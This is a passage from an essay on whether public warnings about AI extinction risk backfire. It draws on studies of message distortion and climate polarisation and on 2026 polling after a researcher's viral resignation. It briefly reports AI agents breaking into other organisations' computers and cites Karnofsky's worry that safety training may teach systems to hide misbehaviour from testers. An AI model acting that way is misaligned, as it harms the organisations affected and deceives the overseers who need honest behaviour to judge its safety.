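The Centre for Effective Altruism based its caution about mass media on fidelity, meaning how much of an idea's content survives as it passes from person to person. *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* compares the problem to the game of telephone, in which a message is distorted as players pass it on. The movement had learned this from "earning to give", the proposal that some people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate much of the money. The full argument, which one advocate discussed in a 15-page philosophy paper and another in a 100-page thesis, involves questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job and what else the person could have done. One of the resulting headlines, "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", left those questions out.

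In this model, fidelity depends on how many ideas there is room for, how deeply people can explore them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting makes it easy to change one's mind. A long conversation does well by these standards, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails all four.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), participants passed information about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent, from one person to the next. The content gradually disappeared, but the impression that triclosan was risky grew.

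Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the exercise with 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the dangers and benefits of either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one for the next, and so on. In the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37 per cent chance of being lost at each step. At that rate, about one statement in ten would survive five handovers (0.63^5). The messages about nuclear energy also became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no significant trend.

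Jagiello and Hills chose nuclear energy because people dread it, and they define a dreaded risk as one that is uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Extinction by AI fits that description. Their experiments didn't test messages about AI, but the frightening conclusion would probably outlast the explanation. After a few retellings, Russell's coffee robot might well become a robot that wants to kill people, and a critic who attacked that version would be answering a claim people had really made.

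The harm may also be hard to undo. Jagiello and Hills put two people in the sixth position of each chain and gave one of them the original, balanced articles. The people who saw the articles distorted 20 per cent of statements, against 61 per cent for those who didn't, but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative. Jagiello and Hills concluded that repeating the balanced facts didn't work. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared only seven messages of each kind, too few to detect a moderate improvement. They also found that people who already knew more about a subject passed on less negative messages, although the effect was not clear for nuclear energy alone.

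The best reply to the fidelity model accepts it but draws a different conclusion. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by someone who had spent more than six years using social media for political campaigns, argues that an organisation's ideas will reach low-fidelity media even if the organisation avoids them. Other people will explain the ideas from memory, and newcomers will meet an "almost you", a version that is slightly or badly wrong. For AI risk, those other people include the makers of the Terminator films. The model is still a good argument against slogans, but it is a poor argument for silence, because a simplified explanation should be compared with what its readers would otherwise have heard, not with a philosophy paper they would never read.

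### The first version people hear

A crude explanation might also make people less receptive to a better one later. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* distinguishes how much people know about a set of ideas from how favourably they feel about them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed this model, argued that publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it can increase support at first while reducing the number of people who might ever accept the idea.

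A crude article about AI risk can convince some readers and still reduce the total number who accept the case. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who have never heard of AI risk, 300 would accept the case if somebody explained it carefully. But a crude article reaches all of them first. It convinces 50 and irritates many of the others, so only 20 per cent of the remaining 950 would now accept the careful explanation. If that explanation then reaches everybody, it convinces another 190, for a total of 240 instead of 300.

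But careful explanations rarely reach everybody. If this one reached only a fifth of the group, it would convince 60 people on its own, while it and the crude article together would convince 88. With these figures, the crude article reduces total support only if the careful one would have reached more than about 45 per cent of the same people. A writer who holds back to protect a better explanation therefore needs some reason to expect that explanation to appear.

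These numbers are invented, and the evidence for this mechanism is thin. *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* cites the criticism that "Join Wall Street. Save the world." attracted. That criticism shows that the article annoyed some people, but not that they would have liked a better one. The model also depends on most people responding well if they understood the idea, which sceptics would dispute. Psychologists do know of a related effect, inoculation, in which weak arguments for a view prepare people to resist stronger ones. The history of AI risk suggests that the effect is not always permanent. Scientists had been reading about killer robots and brilliant programmers in basements for two decades when many of them signed the extinction statement in 2023. Others may have dismissed the subject for good after a bad first encounter, but nobody would have recorded it.

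### When one party adopts the warning

Climate change is the example that worried insiders most, and it is well documented. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on the issue before the negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. In 2000, according to the polling firm Gallup, Democrats were 14 percentage points more likely than Republicans to worry a great deal about climate change. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, although scientists had become more certain.

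In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), the political scientists Merkley and Stecula attribute much of this to who was speaking. Most voters have no time to study a complicated new issue, so they take cues from politicians they trust. They also move away from politicians they dislike, which Merkley and Stecula call out-party cue-taking. Once the news associates an issue with one party's leaders, the other party's voters can turn against it without hearing any argument from their own side. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) also holds politicians and other elites largely responsible, and warns that voters may follow party signals mechanically.

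Merkley and Stecula give the details in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and more than half by 2014. Most were Democrats, and at least 90 per cent of their messages supported climate science or action on emissions. Republicans appeared less often, and their messages were less consistent. When the former vice-president Al Gore released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, about 75 per cent of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. The following year he appeared in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change.

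To see whether the cues affected opinion, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats had been prominent in the news. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans became more sceptical of climate science after reading that Democratic politicians endorsed it. The experiment matters because the polls alone can't rule out some third cause, such as a general hardening of party loyalty.

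The more familiar explanation is that oil companies and conservative think tanks paid for a campaign of denial. Merkley and Stecula argue that the campaign hardly reached the public. People who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25 per cent of articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Stories that emphasised scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to around 10 per cent in 2014, while Republican voters were becoming more sceptical. George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, disagrees. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, he says that the companies and think tanks did "a damned good job of priming the narrative vacuum". He thinks a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist, so counting appearances underestimates the performer's influence.

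Both explanations could be right. Merkley and Stecula concede that organised denial may have influenced Republican politicians, and by President Obama's second term more than 40 per cent of Republican messages opposed climate science or climate policy. Denial could therefore have reached voters through politicians they trusted. The experiment shows that a hostile party's endorsement can put people off, but not how much of the 35-point increase such endorsements caused. Part of that increase could also have come from Democrats becoming more worried, which climate campaigners would be unlikely to consider damage.

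Accurate reporting did not prevent any of this. Almost 60 per cent of relevant climate coverage carried messages from experts who agreed with the consensus, compared with roughly 30 per cent for genetically modified food and less than 10 per cent for nuclear power. Modified food still didn't divide Americans by party in the same way, and Merkley and Stecula think this is because it rarely needed new laws. They conclude that an issue usually becomes more political as it becomes more prominent. They advise recruiting messengers from both parties and avoiding unnecessary political fights. Safety campaigners can recruit from both parties, but they can't always avoid political fights, because most of them want laws.

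Like climate change, AI risk is new to most voters, technical, and mostly about the future, and party cues have the most influence on issues of that kind. But climate scientists largely agreed, whereas Field found no such consensus among people who work on AI. A Republican who followed Trump's opinion on climate science therefore had to reject what most experts said, while one who follows his opinion on rogue AI can find Turing Award winners on either side. Also, unlike oil companies, several AI executives have publicly warned that their product might kill everyone, which makes it harder to present AI risk as one party's attack on business.

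American politicians also did not split along party lines when Congress considered a ban on state AI laws in 2025. The Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn both opposed the ban, and 99 senators voted it down.

Polarisation does not always stop action. On gun control, one of the most divided issues in American politics, majorities in both parties support keeping guns from people under restraining orders for domestic violence. Safety researchers also can't keep AI out of politics by staying silent, since jobs and data centres are enough to make it a political issue. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 interview with Anton Leicht, the hosts pointed to protests against data centres and to models "on the loose", and said the issue felt far more prominent than six months earlier. Leicht thought even a little unemployment caused by AI could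 upend national politics.

### When the date passes

In 2023, while many people in the field were celebrating the extinction statement, a colleague published a piece cautioning that the warnings might have been "too successful too soon". Politicians and senior scientists had staked their reputations on a danger that sounded close. Geoffrey Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years, and news coverage made the danger seem even closer. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than a decade away.

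The note then described an imagined 2028 in which AI has brought benefits, as well as the ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers predicted, but has not caused human extinction. People remember 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resource exhaustion that many now regard as a false alarm. Politicians who spoke up are embarrassed and won't do it again. But in this scenario the danger is real and only just arriving, so the world stops listening when it most needs to. The writer advised colleagues to say clearly that they didn't know when the danger would arrive, and not to antagonise AI ethics researchers, who might look right in five years.

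Readers of the note objected that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody in 2033 would think the subject had been silly. The writer agreed that this was a strong reply. Another reader worried that people who use a helpful and apparently harmless product every day may decide that the "doomers" nearly deprived them of it. So far the first objection has held up better. Three years later AI is much more capable, its agents have broken into other companies' computers, and the warnings of 2023 seem to have lost little credibility. But the predicted dates have also become more precise, and Amodei's remark about a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months could be proved wrong by September 2027.

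How much credibility a forecaster should lose when a catastrophe doesn't happen depends on how likely they said it was. Suppose you are undecided between Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within ten years at about 10 per cent, and a rival who put it at zero. If everyone is still alive after ten years, your confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, since he also thought survival was likely. If he had put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent, your confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. But a headline such as "AI researcher predicts extinction" makes the two forecasts look the same.

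Predictions of extinction have a further handicap, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Their public record can therefore contain only failures, however well founded some were. The American Conservative's writer relies on that record when he doubts AI risk after living through several predicted ends of the world. His doubts also show that safety researchers can lose credibility through other people's failed predictions, even if they are careful about their own.

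### "Then we had better build it first"

Holden Karnofsky described another way a warning can backfire. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. Your friend won't care about the second point without believing the first, so you start there. But the first point is much easier to understand. Your friend accepts it, misses the second, and rushes to make sure the right country or company builds powerful AI before anyone else.

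Karnofsky calls this way of thinking the competition frame, in which the main question is who develops powerful AI first. He contrasts it with the caution frame, in which a race could leave everybody worse off, including the winner. He says he has seen this happen in several important cases, which he doesn't name. He worries most about people in government and national security, who are used to thinking about rival countries.

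Karnofsky therefore considers it risky to say only that AI is enormously important and coming soon. He has the same concern about saying that AI is dangerous without explaining how, since "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". People who hear only that AI is dangerous may also relax too early, concluding that the problem is solved once companies have trained away agents' visible misbehaviour. He fears that this training might instead teach the systems to hide their misbehaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean. Barnett and colleagues find the same sort of progress reassuring, and someone who has heard only that AI is dangerous has no way to judge which view is right.

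Karnofsky would rather spread the idea that a misaligned AI could harm the people who built it, because that removes much of the reason to race. He also wants people to understand why a system might deceive its testers, and why companies should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. He hopes listeners will be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, not just agree with it.

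The history of the industry gives some support to the idea that warnings speed up AI development, since companies founded partly out of concern about safety now race one another. It's unclear how much the warnings contributed, because rich companies would probably have noticed AI's potential without them. Karnofsky himself doesn't think that raising awareness has done more harm than good. Warnings also have this effect only on people who have the means to build AI and haven't yet realised what it could do. In 2013 such people existed, and persuading one billionaire could matter a great deal. By 2026 it would be hard to find an investor or defence ministry unaware of AI's potential, and an essay explaining instrumental convergence to a sceptical psychologist is very unlikely to lead anyone to start a new laboratory.

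### Allies and lost purposes

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners were about to make the debate worse. He doubted that anyone could build a mass movement on complicated arguments about loss of control. He thought a movement would have to recruit people who were already angry about lost jobs, the environment or technology companies, and unite them behind very simple demands.

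Those demands would soon be out of date. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would already be asking for something unworkable. Experts can change their proposals as the technology changes, but a change of aim often feels like betrayal to a movement's members. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall by a percentage point. Leicht therefore expected the movement to drift towards whichever of its members' grievances was easiest to campaign on.

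Leicht also thought that such a movement would do harm even if it failed. Senators had opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the public anger was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising that anger, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as "astroturf", meaning fake grassroots support. He argued that politicians care about 5,000 activists because they suggest that many more people feel the same, not because of their own votes, and that this effect is lost once somebody appears to have organised them.

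Leicht's last concern was guilt by association. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate groups (a "radical flank effect"), but only if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubted that the public could do this in AI safety, where protesters and policy experts may depend on the same donors. An extreme act, such as the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, could then count against people who had nothing to do with it.

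Part of this came true a year after the essay, when RedState and Townhall used Coxon's connections to present his warning as a planned campaign. But organised support isn't necessarily fake. A large majority of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, not just PauseAI members, would find laws on AI reassuring, and a politician who doubts that public support is real can commission a poll. Bannon's campaign against the ban on state laws was also organised, and the senators still took it seriously. Coxon's case may show only that people should disclose the help they receive.

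Leicht's point about changing demands is strongest against moderate campaigns, because a limit on computing power goes out of date, while MIRI's demand that everybody stop does not. He thinks smaller groups would do better if each represented a particular set of people and a particular concern. His model is Encode, which combined its reputation as a youth organisation with a campaign for laws against child sexual abuse material. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* recommends the opposite approach, in which safety advocates go to unions, churches and town halls and build a coalition around shared fears, such as too much power in too few hands. Leicht would reply that a union which joins out of concern for jobs will leave for the same reason. That is probably true, though the union may still have helped to pass a law before it leaves.

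### When one person can decide for everyone

All these mechanisms raise the question of who should decide whether to speak. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of well-meaning people will take a harmful step too often if any one of them can take it alone, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its value. Suppose a piece of outreach would do harm, and each of ten people independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. With 50 people, it rises to more than 99 per cent.

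In the paper's general model, an act has a true value *V*, and each person estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the act is clearly bad, with *V* = −1, one person has about a 16 per cent chance of acting. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their information, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can consider how good the act would seem if everybody else had judged it bad. In the first example, the chance that at least six of the ten would wrongly vote for the act is only about 1 in 7,000. But this figure holds only if people make their mistakes independently.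 If all ten read the same web forum and copy one another's opinion, the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent with or without a vote.

The same mathematics can also be a reason not to stay silent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one person can block a good plan. Suppose that ten scientists would do good by publishing a joint warning, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. There is then a 65 per cent chance that the warning is not published. Silence can also be as irreversible as speech, because a warning that comes after the disaster is useless.

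Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support conformity. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people already have many reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment or of losing money or promotion. Someone who wants a colleague to keep quiet should therefore name the specific harm, and not just appeal to the unilateralist's curse. As a compromise, a commenter on that essay suggested thinking independently but acting jointly with others.

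The curse also becomes a weaker reason to stay silent as more people speak. If nine others might publish a harmful argument, each with a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a tenth person who stays silent has a 39 per cent chance (0.9^9) of keeping it out of circulation. With 50 others, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. In 2013, when a handful of people could have introduced AI risk to the public, one person's restraint could make a real difference. By late 2026 thousands were talking about it, so one writer's silence would have kept almost nothing from the public.

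That calculation applies to harm that happens once, such as revealing a secret. Bad outreach can also do harm gradually, as each careless article puts off a few more readers or gives a critic another foolish quotation. However many other people are talking, a writer can prevent some of this harm by not publishing a careless article, though not by holding back a careful one.

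## What happened when the warnings reached a mass audience in 2026?

Few outsiders had heard the warnings when people first predicted these kinds of damage, but in 2026 the warnings reached a mass audience. In April, a man who feared extinction allegedly attacked an AI executive's home. In September, a researcher's resignation post drew more than 150 million views in about two days.

### From the firebomb to the midterms

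Before dawn on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk, and that officers found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

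The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him (The Decoder, 2026). The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect issued eerie warning to tech CEOs* (2026) adds that he reportedly mused in an internet chat about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. PauseAI condemned the attack, as did Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

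On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces much of his thread, in which he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of that within ten years above 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September.

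Dario Amodei then published a call for slower development, which Altman and Elon Musk supported. Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its sale of shares to the public. By late October, AI and data centres had become issues in several close midterm races.

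Nobody can compare the autumn of 2026 with one in which Coxon kept his job and said nothing. His warning came soon after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and he himself called such events "warning shots". Ball suggests that the post was a final straw for people who were already uneasy. A change in opinion between spring and October could therefore have come from the warnings, the hacks, the election campaign or all three. A lack of change is a little easier to interpret, although opposite effects could have cancelled each other out.

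### Did the public become more worried?

More Americans were already negative about AI than positive. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, using only polls that had recruited people at random, and found this pattern in all five. But four of the five pollsters had finished their interviews by July. The largest of these surveys, which the Pew Research Center ran with 3,488 adults in late June, found 52 per cent "more concerned than excited" about AI and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the first figure was 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has hardly moved since.

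The best comparison across September comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question twice. In March, 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the second sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin on the difference between the two polls is about five points, so the true figure might have risen by about three points or fallen by about seven, but a large rise is unlikely.

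Views on the speed of development were similarly stable. In February, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two questions aren't strictly comparable, because Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 16 per cent did.

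Those questions ask about AI in general, and the warnings were about extinction. The answers on extinction depend heavily on the wording:

- Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38 per cent said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, which together make the widely quoted 73 per cent.
- Politico's pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.
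- Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. One-third saw a "high risk" of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

The Quinnipiac question is easy to agree with, because "future", "could" and "potentially" all weaken the claim. When pollsters ask whether the risk is significant or high, the share who agree falls to a little over a third. Without earlier answers to the same questions, none of these figures shows that the warnings frightened anybody.

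The polls show that concern about extinction has not displaced concern about other harms. In the Ipsos survey, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. About half as many saw a high risk of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents doing so.

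### Did opinion split by party?

These national figures are stable, but Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. The table shows the gap between them in surveys from before and after Coxon's post. The two earliest surveys are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and YouGov (2026).

| Interviews in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | View of AI is negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
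| 29 May–1 June (YouGov) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 22–28 June (Pew, in Roser) | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| 13–15 September (Politico, in The Blaze) | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 24–28 September (AP-NORC, in Pointer) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| 9–13 October (Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH) | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
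| 9–13 October (Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH) | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The partisan gaps were all 7 points or less before September and 14 or more after it. The questions differ, and Politico's pollster sorted people by 2024 vote instead of by party. But YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question, and the partisan gap grew by 17 points between their polls. If each poll included about 400 supporters of each party, sampling error could account for roughly 11 points of that change. Some of the rest could come from the pollsters' different methods.

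However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties considered it highly important to keep AI under human control.

The parties had also begun to move apart before Coxon resigned. Republicans were the more worried party from 2021 until June 2025, when a Pew survey found the two level, at 50 and 51 per cent (prorevnews, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). A year later Democrats were the more worried party by seven points. A Republican president who promotes AI is an obvious possible cause.

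Then, in September, prominent politicians took opposing sides, giving voters the kind of party cue that Merkley and Stecula blame for the split on climate change. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, became a leading advocate of a ban, while Trump called the warnings a hoax. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for polarisation than for any other predicted kind of damage, though the warnings may only have sped it up.

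Partisan division over AI has not gone as far as it did over climate. About half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, despite what their president says. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21 per cent trusted Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

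### Why do so few worried people name AI as the top problem?

Every month Gallup asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than half a per cent of answers from May to July and 1 per cent in August and September. Gallup rounds these figures, so the actual increase could be as small as a move from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. The increase came in August, after the Hugging Face hack but before Coxon's post.

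This measures salience, meaning how highly people rank an issue against others, and it can stay near zero while almost everyone is worried. If every voter in a country rated their worry about AI at 8 out of 10 and their worry about the economy at 9, they would all appear very concerned in a poll about AI, but none would name it as the most important problem. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October.

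Gallup also asks about "today", while Quinnipiac asks about future systems. Someone who expects AI to become lethal in 2033 could be very concerned about it and still name inflation to Gallup without contradiction. Some worries about AI are also probably recorded under other headings. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, is mainly afraid that self-driving trucks will take his job, so he might well answer "unemployment" if Gallup called him.

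AI risk is a low priority for most people. This probably limits the damage outreach can do, since people rarely fight with their neighbours over low-priority issues, but it also limits the benefit.

### How much of the message survived?

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Coxon's date, the end of the decade, with Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent over ten years. It gave a chance of more than 10 per cent that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, in the summer of 2030, and attributed this "specific forecast" to a whistleblower at Anthropic. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by that summer would be about 4 per cent (1 − 0.9^0.375). The article is partly a joke about pensions, but a reader would have no reason to doubt the number.

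Headlines exaggerated the polls too. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) was about the Politico survey, in which the most commonly chosen of the three risk levels was "moderate".

Both men had also made reassuring statements, which spread less widely. Hubinger wrote that current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," and said he feared a system able to improve itself faster than people can supervise it. International Business Times reported both reassurances.

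Coxon was responsible for some of the confusion. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, which was more alarming than his original post. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the pressure to cut corners there later. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to explain what anybody should do, though he had briefly suggested a temporary ban on improving models and more coordination between companies.

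These examples fit the prediction that people remember a frightening conclusion longer than the explanation for it, though a handful of articles can't show how common such errors were. Theusch explained the danger to reporters by describing *The Terminator*, and added that "people relate to that". He could have said the same ten years ago. Coxon isn't responsible for the influence of a 1984 film, but 150 million views don't seem to have changed how people picture the danger.

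### Did the critics become more hostile?

Some of the reaction targeted Coxon personally, as Gary Marcus describes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), a post that mainly attacks the warning itself. People apparently on the political right spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which Marcus thinks may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Another thread called Coxon a Democratic operative, without real evidence. Somebody else dismissed him as an entry-level employee, although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

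Marcus himself was much fairer. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believe, but that he was speculating outside his expertise about the end of humanity. He complained that journalists rarely separate these two kinds of claim. Marcus's title answers a stronger claim than Coxon made, since Coxon only said what could happen. But Marcus also argued that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's real harms worse.

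Marcus still supported regulation despite this disagreement. On 5 October he warned on Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by the Irish Times, considers forecasts of doom more harmful than helpful. But she also objects that the people making decisions about AI are gambling with other people's lives, which is very close to what Coxon wrote.

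Other critics were harsher. The writer Cal Newport presented the replies from Anthropic's staff as a threat by the company to kill billions of people. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction, and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. But he was speaking to an interviewer who put the opposing arguments to him at length (Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*), and the magazine Persuasion ran an essay the same week on why it was time to worry. The news site Zeteo also published both sides, with an essay by Nate Soares one day and a rebuttal by the technology critic Paris Marx the next. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* argues that the warnings serve the industry.

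The claim of a coordinated campaign also predated September. That spring, Transformer quoted the investor Marc Andreessen dismissing efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The publicity work around Coxon's resignation gave people who already held this view something to cite and probably made them more confident, but it can't have created their hostility.

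The April attack could have harmed the cause more than any column. Leicht had feared that the public would blame moderate groups for radical acts, and reporters did start asking questions. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) examined two protest groups within days of the attack, although PauseAI had no known part in it. The field had faced a similar danger before. The Center for AI Safety had parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

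Opinion polls show no sign that the attack discredited the wider cause of slowing AI development. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63 per cent in February and 71 per cent in a YouGov poll in May, a month after the attack. But these polls did not measure trust in PauseAI or in safety researchers, so either may have lost public trust even if support for slower development did not fall. Some people online cheered the suspect.

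The attack is still a harm in its own right, and the suspect's writings link it to the fear of extinction more directly than any poll could. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. Transformer makes a similar case, noting that decades of climate activism did not produce comparable violence against oil executives. Both want a larger movement, but one attack is not enough to show whether one would have restrained this man or encouraged him.

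### Did the warnings change policy?

Amodei's call for slower development has the clearest link to the warnings. It came within days of them, and The Blaze states that they prompted it. But Amodei had his own reasons for concern, including the summer's agent incidents, and Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Sanders's bill is harder to attribute to Coxon, because Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, seven months before the resignation. If outreach influenced him, that private conversation is at least as likely a cause as a viral post. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during the public alarm, but its agents had just broken into other organisations' computers, so it had reason to be cautious anyway.

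The White House accord is voluntary and calls for internal and external reviews of AI companies' work. Trump continued to oppose slowing down, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Members of both parties proposed binding measures in Congress, but none was likely to advance before the midterms.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on the Washington Post, reports that some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's AI policy before the election. They did so chiefly over data centres, which voters can see. Although support for safety standards is much broader than opposition to any one data centre, a senator has little to fear from voters who want the standards but vote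 on the economy.

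## Does explaining or correcting change sceptics' minds?

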